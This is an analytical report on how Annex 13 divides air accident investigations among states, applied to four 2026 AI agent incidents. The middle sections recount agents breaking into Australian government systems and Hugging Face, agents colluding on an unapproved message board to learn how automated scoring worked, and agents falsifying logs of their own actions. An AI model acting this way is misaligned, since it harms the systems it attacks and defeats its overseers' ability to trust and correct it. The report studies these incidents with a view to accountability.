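# Dividing the right to investigate AI incidents among states

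## How Annex 13 divides an air accident investigation among states

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. It determines which country runs an investigation, which others may join, what each may see and what each must hand over. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, adopted the first edition in April 1951. The thirteenth edition, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), applies today.

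States have no such agreement for artificial intelligence (AI). A company in one country may train an AI model, a company in a second may build a product on it, the computers that run it may be in a third, and the person it harms may live in a fourth. If all four governments want to investigate, no agreed rule determines which of them leads or whether the others may see the evidence. Aviation has had working rules for this for three-quarters of a century. Much depends on their details, such as the difference between "shall" and "should", or between a right to examine wreckage and a right to see test results.

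### What a safety investigation is for

Annex 13 governs what are usually called safety investigations. Under paragraph 3.1, their sole objective is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Police, prosecutors and courts may look into the same crash, but paragraph 5.4.1 requires the safety investigation to stay separate from any proceeding that apportions blame. Paragraph 3.2 also requires each state to set up an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator. This independence matters because the regulator may have contributed to the accident by approving a bad design or overlooking a badly run airline.

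Separation also helps investigators get open testimony. ICAO explains in its notes on protected records that people stop talking openly to investigators when they fear that their words will be used in court or reported in the newspapers. Paragraph 5.12 therefore bars the investigating state from releasing certain material for purposes other than accident investigation, including cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, medical details and the draft report. An authority that the state designates, which may be a court, can lift the bar after weighing the value of disclosure against the likely damage to the current investigation and later ones. If a litigant or prosecutor wants a record, the authority must first be satisfied that the proceedings cannot settle a material fact without it.

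The investigation produces a public report with findings, causes and safety recommendations. The recommendations are not binding, but a state that receives one has ninety days to describe what it has done or is considering, or to explain why it will do nothing.

States must investigate every accident, and also every serious incident involving an aircraft with a maximum mass above 2,250 kilograms. ICAO defines an accident as an event involving a death or serious injury, major damage to the aircraft, or a missing aircraft. A serious incident is an event in which an accident was highly probable but did not happen, so it differs from an accident only in its result.

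### The five state roles

Chapter 1 of the Annex defines five roles on which the remaining rules depend. The State of Occurrence is the state in whose territory the accident or incident happens. The State of Registry is the state whose register lists the aircraft. The State of the Operator is the state where the operator has its principal place of business or, if it has none, its permanent residence. The State of Design has jurisdiction over the organisation responsible for the type design, which all aircraft of one model share. The State of Manufacture has jurisdiction over the organisation responsible for final assembly of the aircraft, engine or propeller. Since 26 November 2026, this last definition has also covered the ground station of a remotely piloted aircraft.

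Suppose a French company designs an airliner, a German company assembles it, its owner registers it in Ireland, a Portuguese airline flies it, and it crashes in Morocco. Five states each hold one role, though more often one state holds several. When states first drew up the rules, the State of Registry was normally also the State of the Operator, and only the later growth of aircraft leasing changed that.

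The definitions work because they rest on facts that an official can check quickly: a location, an entry in a register, a head office, a company's legal seat. Registration is the clearest of these. The treaty itself, which the United Nations published as *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1948), gives an aircraft the nationality of the state that registers it (Article 17) and rules out valid registration in two states at once (Article 18). For manufacturing, the words "final assembly" similarly identify a single state. An airliner contains parts from many suppliers, and their states acquire no role merely by having made a component. A state that designed or built the engines or other major components may still ask to take part, and the investigating state may ask it to.

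### From running the investigation to receiving the facts

Annex 13 gives states different levels of rights in an investigation. Here, "lead state" means the state with the most rights, which the Annex calls the state conducting the investigation.

| Position | Which states hold it | What it brings | Draft report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | State of Occurrence, or a state to which it delegates | Conduct of the investigation, control of the evidence, the final report | Writes it |
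| Full participation | States of Registry, the Operator, Design and Manufacture | An accredited representative with nine entitlements | May comment |
| Limited participation | Any state that supplied information, facilities or experts on request | An accredited representative, whose role the lead state may narrow | May comment |
| Expert status | States whose citizens died or suffered serious injuries | A visit to the scene, publicly releasable facts, news of progress, the final report | No right to see it |

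Paragraph 5.1 gives the lead to the State of Occurrence. That state must open an investigation and is responsible for conducting it, though it may delegate all or part of the work to another state or a regional investigation body by mutual consent. Its investigator-in-charge has unhampered access to the wreckage, flight recorders and air traffic records, and unrestricted control over them. Its investigation authority decides how extensive the investigation will be, based on the safety lessons it expects to find.

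The lead state also controls the release of information about the investigation. Other participants may not disclose progress or findings without its consent, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) says on its website that it will not release a report when another country's authority conducts the investigation. The lead state must publish a final report, within twelve months if possible. If it misses that date, it must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

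Under paragraph 5.18, the States of Registry, the Operator, Design and Manufacture may each appoint an accredited representative, usually an investigator from the state's own authority. Paragraph 5.25 gives the representative nine entitlements. The representative may visit the scene, examine the wreckage, and obtain witness information and suggest areas of questioning. Representatives also have full access to all relevant evidence as soon as possible and receive copies of all pertinent documents. They may take part in reading out the recorders and in work away from the scene, such as component examinations, tests and simulations. They may also attend progress meetings, including the deliberations on causes and recommendations, and make submissions on any element of the investigation. They do all this under the control of the investigator-in-charge and have no vote on the cause of the accident.

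States can also be required to take part. After an accident to an aircraft over 2,250 kilograms, each of the four states must appoint a representative if the lead state specifically requests it.

Under paragraph 5.23, any other state that provides information, facilities or experts at the lead state's request may appoint an accredited representative. For example, many states have no laboratory that can read out a damaged flight recorder, so the lead state may ask another country to do it. The lead state may limit the representative's role to the matters on which the representative's state helped. It may also invite states to appoint representatives if they provide a base for field work, join in search and rescue or wreckage recovery, or are home to a commercial partner of the airline.

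A state has far fewer rights if its only connection to the accident is that its citizens died or were seriously injured. Paragraph 5.27 lets it appoint an expert, who may visit the scene, receive the facts that the lead state has approved for public release, follow the investigation's progress and obtain a copy of the final report. In guidance on its overseas work, Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the AAIB (2025), says these rights are narrower because an expert would not normally have information that could directly help the investigators. The expert has no right to take part in the investigation, receive sensitive unpublished facts or comment on drafts.

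The investigation into the crash of Air India flight AI171 shows how much less access a state has with expert status than with one of the five roles. The Boeing 787 crashed in Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people on board and on the ground. India leads the investigation. The United States, as the state of design and manufacture, participates fully in the technical work through the NTSB. Britain holds none of the five roles and has only expert status. Britain's AAIB turned down a request for a technical review because an expert has "no entitlement to information on the technical aspects of the investigation", according to a letter quoted in the Lokmat Times. A year after the crash, the AAIB's *Anniversary Statement* (2026) described its continuing work as passing on to affected families the information that India had approved for release.

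Before publishing, the lead state must send its draft report to the States of Registry, the Operator, Design and Manufacture and to any other participating state. Paragraph 6.3 gives them thirty days to comment, or sixty if a state notifies the lead state that it needs longer. The lead state must then include the substance of the comments in the report or, if the commenting state prefers, append the comments. A state that disagrees with the findings cannot change them, but it can have its technical objections appended to the published report.

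### What states owe in return

Even before any investigator arrives, paragraph 3.3 requires the State of Occurrence to keep the aircraft in safe custody and protect the evidence, including by photographing anything that might disappear. If one of the other four states asks it to leave the wreckage undisturbed until a representative can inspect it, it must comply as far as is reasonably practicable under paragraph 3.4. Rescuing people and removing dangers take priority.

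Under paragraph 4.1, the State of Occurrence must also notify the other four states with a minimum of delay, as well as ICAO if the aircraft is above 2,250 kilograms or is a jet aeroplane. It must send the notification without waiting for missing details. A serious incident in the air may be known to the airline but to nobody in the country below, in which case the State of Registry or the State of the Operator must notify the State of Occurrence. The states that receive a notification must reply with any relevant information they have on the aircraft and crew and say whether they will send a representative.

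Under paragraph 5.14, any state, whether or not it holds a role, must on request give the lead state all the relevant information it has. Paragraph 5.15 adds a duty for states whose facilities or services the aircraft used, or would normally have used, before the accident. They must pass on what they know, and the paragraph does not make this depend on a request.

Access to evidence has still been contentious. Paragraph 5.4.3 requires a state to ensure that investigations have unrestricted access to all "available" evidential material. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) explains that states wanted to delete the word "available" because an authority could misread it as a condition on sharing sensitive data with investigators. ICAO's council adopted the change on 27 March 2026 as part of Amendment 20, which takes effect on 23 November 2028.

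### How airlines and manufacturers come in

The people who know most about an aircraft usually work for the company that built it or the company that flew it. Neither company has an independent right to take part in the investigation. Their staff take part as advisers to an accredited representative, who supervises them, and they have the same duty of confidentiality.

Paragraph 5.19 requires the State of the Operator or the State of Registry to give its representative at least one adviser proposed by the airline. Paragraph 5.20 gives the States of Design and Manufacture the right, but not the duty, to appoint advisers proposed by the designer and the manufacturer. In practice the NTSB draws its advisers from American manufacturers and operators, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and from its own investigators. If neither of the relevant states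 appoints a representative, the lead state should invite the company directly, on terms set by the lead state's procedures.

This arrangement brings in expertise that no government has, but it also creates a conflict of interest, because an engineer who can explain why a part failed may work for the firm with the most to lose from the explanation. Sending that engineer through a government representative puts a public official between the firm and the evidence, although the firm still has an interest in the result.

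### When the first state does not act

If the State of Occurrence neither investigates nor delegates the investigation, paragraph 5.1.3 allows other states to ask it in writing to delegate the investigation to them. The State of Registry has the first right to ask, followed by the State of the Operator, the State of Design and the State of Manufacture. If the State of Occurrence agrees, or does not reply within thirty days, the requesting state should investigate with whatever information is available. As worded, the paragraph gives the requesting state no such permission if the State of Occurrence refuses within thirty days.

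A state may therefore start an investigation if its request goes unanswered. Under Note 7 to the same rule, however, a request does not necessarily bring access to the accident site, the wreckage or any other evidence in the State of Occurrence. Without that access, investigators have to work from design files, maintenance records and whatever other countries will share.

Paragraph 5.2 covers accidents in a state that has not joined the Convention and does not intend to investigate as Annex 13 prescribes. The State of Registry or, failing that, the State of the Operator, Design or Manufacture should try to investigate in cooperation with the state where the accident happened. If cooperation fails, the state attempting the investigation should carry it out alone with the information it has. Such cases are now rare because ICAO has 193 member states.

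When an accident happens over the high seas or cannot definitely be placed in any state's territory, paragraph 5.3 requires the State of Registry to investigate. The states nearest to an accident in international waters must give what help they can. If the State of Registry does nothing, the thirty-day procedure applies again, starting with the State of the Operator.

These rules differ in force. Paragraphs 5.1 and 5.3 are Standards, which use "shall" and to which, by ICAO's definition, states will conform. Paragraphs 5.1.3 and 5.2 are Recommended Practices, which use "should" and to which states will endeavour to conform. The primary assignments are therefore Standards, while most of the fallbacks are only recommended. None of these rules assigns the investigation to a state whose only connection to the accident is that its citizens died.

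### Why these states, in this order

Annex 13 gives no general explanation of why some states have a larger role in an investigation than others, but one can infer three grounds from its rules: control of the evidence, knowledge of the aircraft, and a stake in the harm. The state that holds the wreckage leads the investigation, and states that know the aircraft participate fully. A state with only a stake in the harm may visit the site and receives the information that can be made public, a little before the public does.

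The history of the text supports this reading. The 1944 treaty mentioned only the state where the accident happened and the state of registration. In 1962 ICAO's assembly in Rome asked for a study of how states of manufacture could lend their experts, so that investigations could draw on specialised knowledge. An amendment that applied from August 1966 then gave rights to the State of Manufacture. States whose citizens had died gained rights ten years later, and those rights were weaker.

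The State of Registry fits less well. It issues or validates the aircraft's airworthiness certificate and the crew's licences, so it knows something about both, but its claim seems to rest at least as much on legal responsibility. In guidance on leased aircraft, ICAO says it is important that any state that has assumed responsibility for an aircraft's safety can take part in the investigation. Responsibility could reasonably count as a separate ground. In aviation, the responsible state tends to have relevant knowledge too, because a state that certifies an aircraft also collects records about it.

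Control of the evidence is likewise hard to separate from sovereignty. The state where an aircraft crashes controls the crash site, and would still control it if the Annex gave someone else the lead. Note 7 is more or less an admission of this.

The scheme's weakness is that the state with the wreckage may also be a suspect. When ICAO announced Amendment 20, it referred to recent accidents linked to suspected deliberate interference, and to investigations that states had ended early or transferred entirely to other organisations, so that final reports came late or never. Under the amendment's guidance, a state with a conflict of interest may delegate the investigation, or invite ICAO or third states to observe it. The European Commission says this delegation is voluntary. So ICAO's members left the lead with the state where the wreckage lies, even though they had the shooting down of aircraft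 in mind.

### How firmly the rules bind

Annex 13 builds on Article 26 of the Convention, which applies when an aircraft of one member state has an accident in another member state that involves death or serious injury, or that points to a serious technical defect in the aircraft or in air navigation facilities. The state where the accident occurs must hold an inquiry, following ICAO's procedure so far as its own laws permit. It must let the state of registration appoint observers, and must send that state the report and findings. Only the Annex gives roles to the operator's state, the designer's, the manufacturer's and the victims'.

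The Annex is much easier to change than the treaty. Article 37 requires ICAO to adopt standards on a list of subjects that includes accident investigation, and Article 54 requires its council to issue them as annexes. Under Article 90, a new annex or an amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the council. It takes effect after three months, or a longer period that the council sets, unless a majority of member states register disapproval. No state has to ratify it. ICAO had amended Annex 13 nineteen times by 2024.

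Standards are easy to adopt, but states can also easily opt out of them. Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard, or thinks it necessary to do something different, must notify ICAO of the difference at once. Each state decides for itself what is impracticable or necessary. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that will not change its own rules to match has sixty days to give notice. The council then informs all the other states.

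States use this power routinely, often over minor details. The FAA's *Differences From ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* even covers the colours of American heliport beacons. Members of the European Union coordinate their filings. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision* (2026), a March 2026 text on Amendment 20, requires the Commission to submit a paper on any differences at least two months before ICAO's deadline, so that the member states can notify them on the Union's behalf.

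States may deviate from any provision of Annex 13 except the three duties in Article 26 of the treaty, which are to hold the inquiry, to admit observers from the state of registration and to send that state the report. The ICAO council recorded this in a resolution of 13 April 1951, which ICAO still prints in the foreword to the Annex. For accidents within Article 26, only those duties are guaranteed. A state can depart from the rules on the nine entitlements, the advisers and the comments on the draft by writing a letter. The European Commission describes ICAO's standards as binding on all member states, which is accurate if "binding" means that a state must either comply or declare that it does not.

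### The chain behind an AI system

An AI system reaches the people it affects through a chain of organisations that may be in different countries. The first is the developer, which trains the model. Training produces the model's weights, a very large file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy and run on suitable computers. The home state is the country where the developer has its principal place of business.

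The next party is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. It writes instructions for the model, connects it to data and software tools, and offers the result to customers or staff. The model usually runs in a cloud company's data centres, and the country where those computers are located is the host state. When a user types a request or sets the system a task, the request goes to the data centre, where the model computes a response that is sent back to the user. Each organisation along the way may keep its own records of the exchange.

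The number of companies and countries involved varies. A developer that offers its own chatbot is also the deployer, and may own the data centre. A developer that publishes its weights for download may not know who runs them or where. A cloud company may spread one customer's requests over several countries.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. An affected state is one whose people, organisations or systems the incident harmed. The person harmed need not be the user. For example, a Dutch recruitment agency might screen applicants with an American model running in an Irish data centre and wrongly reject a qualified nurse in Kenya. The United States is then the home state, Ireland the host state and Kenya an affected state. The agency is the deployer and its recruiter is the user. The nurse may never find out that an AI system read her application.

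## Four AI incidents of 2026 and the states they touched

In 2026, AI agents from two American companies interfered with computer systems that the companies had not told them to touch. An AI agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each step. Four of these incidents affected, or may have affected, people or organisations outside the United States.

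OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, developed the models involved in three of the incidents, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, developed those involved in the other. Both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco, so the United States is the home state in all four. In the three later incidents the developer was also the deployer, because each company was training or testing its own models with no customer involved.

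### Messages on a German wiki

In May, OpenAI agents posted about 18,000 messages on a wiki that German software developers use, as The Brussels Times and the news agency Belga reported on 7 September.

Germany is the obvious affected state only because the wiki's users are German. Its owner and server may both be in another country. It is also unclear where the agents ran, who first traced the messages to OpenAI, and whether anyone told a German authority before the story reached the press.

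### The Medicare statistics portal

Far more is known about the Australian incident, because OpenAI published a statement about it and the government later released its emails. Services Australia is the federal agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It runs the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures such as spending.

On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for its models' unauthorised access to Australian government websites during internal training and evaluation in June. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reprints much of the statement. The model that reached the Medicare service was an experimental one that OpenAI did not intend to release, and it lacked some of the safeguards on the company's public products.

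OpenAI had asked this model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and gained access to non-public parts of the service. It ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

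*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts the access at about 4 to 5am on 19 June in eastern Australia. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, compiled this timeline from the government's emails. In California it was still 18 June, the date most accounts give. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency.

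OpenAI discovered the incident in mid-August, during a review of older training and evaluation runs that it had begun after the Hugging Face break-in in July. Its security team had recorded the Medicare access by 12 August, and OpenAI told Services Australia 29 days later.

It did so in an email that arrived at 2.42am on 10 September, at an address where Services Australia takes security tip-offs from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Services Australia's web page for public tip-offs, *Report a cyber security system risk*, tells anyone who wants to report a cyber-attack to go instead to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency.

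Services Australia's staff checked the inbox once a day. They missed the email on 10 September and found it at 2.12pm on Friday the 11th. On Monday 14 September they began checking whether the weakness was real, and on Tuesday the 15th they confirmed it. They told the signals directorate the same day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and other outlets. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, although the email had offered them.

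The government therefore caused some of the delay, but OpenAI caused most of it, as 84 days passed between the access and the email. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and says that Altman did not mention the incident. The wording of the email may also have slowed the response, because Services Australia began by verifying a weakness when OpenAI was reporting something its model had already done.

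In its email, OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. Eighteen days later, OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email would have had no reason to replace its credentials.

### Australia's response

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident in New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly. He said that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files, according to the transcript dated 24 September (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). Two weeks after OpenAI's email, a forensic investigation was under way with the signals directorate's help, partly to find out which other government systems the agent had affected.

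OpenAI knew of three other Australian bodies involved and notified them on different days. It notified the Victorian Department of Health on 10 September, the same day as Services Australia. OpenAI's agents had retrieved survey statistics and configuration details from a reporting system at the department, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible. On 18 September, OpenAI told the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research that a model using the bureau's public crime map had received internal logs and configuration data. It did not notify the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare until 24 September, the date of Albanese's announcement.

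OpenAI explained the last delay by saying that the activity at the institute had not met its thresholds for disclosure. The agents had downloaded statistics that appeared to be public, and their attempts to get past access controls had failed. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI has not said what those thresholds are. Until the company changed its mind, it was using an unpublished test to decide whether to tell an Australian agency that AI agents had tried to get into the agency's systems.

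On the day of the disclosure, Marles said a government taskforce would examine whether anyone had broken Australian law and whether the law was adequate for such cases. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), he called the delay in reporting unacceptable but the impact "relatively minor", because the agent had reached aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. Parliament's joint select committee on AI also took up the incident, and the Department of Home Affairs told agencies to take stock of their old computer systems. Bot Mutiny's account of 3 October covers these steps but mentions no police referral or finding that the access was unlawful.

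The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI also promised to fund better cyber defences and set up a local response team, separate from the government's taskforce. The newspaper describes the incident as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

It may not have been a hack in the usual sense. Bot Mutiny reports that The Record, a cyber security news outlet, found signs in archived copies of the portal that it had offered some of this access to any guest. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record it was still unclear whether the word "hack" applied. But The Record wrote before OpenAI's fuller statement and did not address the commands or the credentials. The agent's activity logs might settle the question, but neither OpenAI nor the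 government had released them by early October.

The parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the affected organisations. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), he also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a notice from the company about a sixth.

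On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at Senator Fatima Payman's request. The hour-by-hour timings above come from these messages, which also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready to. The government has said it is considering a duty to report AI-related cyber incidents, which both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome. It plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

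### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. It is an American company with headquarters in New York, but its founders are French and it has an office in Paris.

In July, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, which tests whether AI agents can exploit known weaknesses in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents using several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model. Faults in the test made some agents' tasks impossible, and those agents began looking for ways to cheat.

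The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated on a message board OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July and wound down the next day.

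OpenAI disclosed the break-in later in July. According to The Decoder, the early explanation was that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. This difference matters for prevention because better protection of the answers would not have removed that aim.

Two governments have since acted. The European Commission sent OpenAI a request for information in October. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. It is unclear whether OpenAI told any government privately before it told the public.

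### What METR was allowed to see

METR's work is the closest thing to a published safety investigation in these four cases. METR tried to explain what the agents did and why, and published its findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. It had no legal power to demand evidence, so it depended on OpenAI's permission throughout.

METR researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits, working with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The original plan was a single two-day visit at the end of July. OpenAI then invited them back twice in August, the second time to give them more complete records after METR had pointed out gaps.

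The researchers received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. METR praised OpenAI for giving this substantial access.

OpenAI, however, limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. That excluded earlier incidents during training and a later one in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI also excluded from the investigation how it had conducted its own inquiry and what it planned to fix. In an air accident investigation, the lead state's investigators would decide the scope, not the manufacturer.

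OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to the company had more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. As a safeguard, METR could state at the top of its report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation. METR wrote there that, except where the text notes otherwise, the redactions took out nothing that mattered to the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this because they cannot see what was removed.

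METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at roughly $400,000. METR also says it needs good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. It says these concerns influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

Some of the difficulties did not result from OpenAI's terms, and a state investigator with full legal powers would have met them too. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A small part of the activity of the agents under investigation was missing from the data. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, those agents had falsified, on a small scale, parts of the record of their own actions.

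The Decoder reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

### Anthropic's tests

Less is public about the fourth incident. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude reached the internet during testing in the summer and attacked three outside organisations. The developer was again running its own model, and it made the incident public itself.

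Where the three organisations are based matters a lot to any government deciding whether it has an interest. When the European Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI requests for information in October, it was still trying to find out whether the agents had hit any organisation in the European Union. Australia had asked a similar question. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. His answer covered only government systems, and the committee had no evidence besides Anthropic's search.

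The Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company by early December. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to do so that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that it was assessing the two companies' replies. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers incidents that happen during internal testing.

### The states and bodies involved

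| | German wiki, May | Medicare portal, June | Hugging Face, July | Anthropic's tests, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home state | United States | United States | United States | United States |
| Who was running the system | OpenAI, by the press account | OpenAI, in training and evaluation | OpenAI, in a cybersecurity evaluation | Anthropic, in testing |
| Where the computing took place | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
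| Who suffered the harm | A wiki with German users | Services Australia | Hugging Face, an American company with an office in France | Three organisations, locations unclear |
| How it came to light | Press report of 7 September; first discovery unclear | OpenAI's review of old runs, by 12 August | OpenAI's announcement in July; first discovery unclear | Anthropic's announcement; first discovery unclear |
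| First notice to a government | Unclear | OpenAI's email of 10 September | Unclear | Unclear |
| Outside inquiries and proceedings | Unclear | Forensic investigation, government taskforce, parliamentary committee | METR, European Commission, California's lawsuit | European Commission |

The largest gap is the host state, where the agents were running. In the long passages that Gibson reprints, OpenAI says that the Medicare incident happened during "internal training and evaluation" but does not say where. The agents could have been running in the United States or in any other country where the company uses data centres. METR's researchers studied the records at OpenAI's premises, which they could have done wherever the computers were.

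### Who had evidence of their own

Services Australia learned of the Medicare incident from an email from OpenAI, and the signals directorate and the prime minister's office then learned of it through the same email. Once Services Australia knew where to look, it had evidence of its own, because it controlled the portal and its staff could test the weakness. But OpenAI held the instructions it had given the model and the model's record of what it did. In early October, the assurance that the agent had seen no personal records rested on OpenAI's account and on what the government said it believed.

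Evidence about the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare came from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, as well as from OpenAI. Transluce found that groups of agents it linked to OpenAI had probed the institute's website and two American sites in May and June. OpenAI told The Record that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. Bot Mutiny notes that Transluce also reported rudimentary hacking attempts by AI agents against the US Education Department and Library and Archives Canada, and that officials in both countries said they had seen no sign of a compromise. Outside observers can therefore sometimes detect agents at work without a developer's help, though in these cases it took a specialist lab.

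The German case may be another exception. Posts on a wiki are normally visible to its users, who would have noticed 18,000 of them even if they could not tell whose agents were responsible.

The European Commission had the companies' public announcements and whatever the companies chose to send in reply to its questions. It needed to ask whether the agents had harmed anyone in the EU, so it could not have learned this from the announcements alone.

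More governments may be in Australia's position than have said so. OpenAI told the Australian committee that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was still searching about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents, using some 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Only OpenAI can search these records, so if no one else noticed an incident, a government will learn of it only if the company finds it and decides to report it.

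## State of Occurrence: where an AI incident happens

### Why a crash has one place

The State of Occurrence is the state where an accident "occurs", a word that ICAO does not define. The lack of a definition hardly matters for a crash, because the aircraft comes to rest in one place and the official notification must give its latitude and longitude. The dead and injured are usually in or near the aircraft, as are its broken parts and recorders, so one country has both the harm and most of the physical evidence. Its police can close nearby roads, and its courts can make a landowner let the investigators in.

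The place of an accident is also clear before anyone knows the cause. On 1 July 2002 two aircraft collided above Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. The air traffic controller responsible for both was working in Zurich for Skyguide, a Swiss company. Germany led the investigation because the aircraft came down there. If the lead had depended on where the main error happened, the two countries would have needed the investigation's findings to decide who should conduct it.

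Evidence is more likely to leave the place of occurrence in a serious incident than in an accident. Two airliners that nearly collide leave no wreckage, and each carries its recorders on to its destination, which may be in another country. If the aircraft lands outside the State of Occurrence, Annex 13 requires the State of Registry or the State of the Operator to supply the flight recorder data on request. The State of Occurrence still leads the investigation by default, but a note suggests that it consider delegating the investigation to one of those two states if that would be more practical.

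### Four candidate places

An AI incident could be located in at least four places: where the model ran, where someone gave the instruction, where people felt the harm, and where the failure entered the model in training. In the example of the Kenyan nurse whom a Dutch recruitment agency wrongly rejects, these places are in four different countries. In the incidents of 2026, they are in at least two.

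| Candidate place | The rejected nurse | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model computed | Ireland | Unclear | Unclear |
| Where someone gave the instruction | Netherlands | Probably the United States | Probably the United States |
| Where people felt the harm | Kenya, or the Netherlands, where the job was | Australia | United States, possibly others |
| Where the failure entered in training | United States | Probably the United States | Probably the United States |

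**Computing.** The place where the model computed seems closest to a crash site, because it has a building, machines and an address. But neither company has made that address public for any of the four incidents. A model may also compute in one place and act in another. The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies* reports Hugging Face's finding that the agents took over a test environment on another provider's infrastructure and used it as their base for the whole campaign. If that infrastructure was in a different country from the computers running the model, a rule based on computing would have to specify which location counts.

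A further difficulty is that the place of computing could change several times during one incident. An agent's task may take hundreds of steps, each a separate request to the model, and a cloud company may send successive requests to different data centres based on spare capacity, which is unrelated to the harm.

**Instruction.** The place where an instruction was given is easier to find if a person typed it. For the Medicare incident, that place was probably in the United States, where OpenAI has its headquarters, but the company has offices elsewhere and its staff may not have written each task by hand. A more basic objection is that an investigator would find nothing wrong there, because OpenAI had made a harmless request for the model to look up spending on skin medicines.

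Agents can also prompt one another, as they could on the message board METR studied in the Hugging Face case. An agent that joined the attack after reading another agent's message was arguably acting on an instruction that no person had given and that came from wherever the other agent was running.

Locating an incident by where the harm occurred works best for the Medicare incident. The agent entered an Australian government system, Australian officials had to deal with it, and nobody has suggested that the harm occurred anywhere else. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to place because the company has its headquarters in the United States, but its servers and users may be elsewhere. According to The Stack's headline, two more technology companies were also affected.

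The European Commission has had to ask Anthropic about its tests and OpenAI about its incidents as a whole. Its questions cover how many incidents there were and where they affected the EU, according to a Rapporteur article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). An open letter from The Future Society and other groups, in the same newsletter, already states that AI systems had attacked European IT systems. So it may not be obvious to a government that harm occurred on its own territory.

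A definition based on harm also fails for near misses. If a developer stops an agent before it reaches any outside system, nobody has felt any harm, so no state qualifies as the State of Occurrence. A near miss in aviation still has a location because it happened where the aircraft were.

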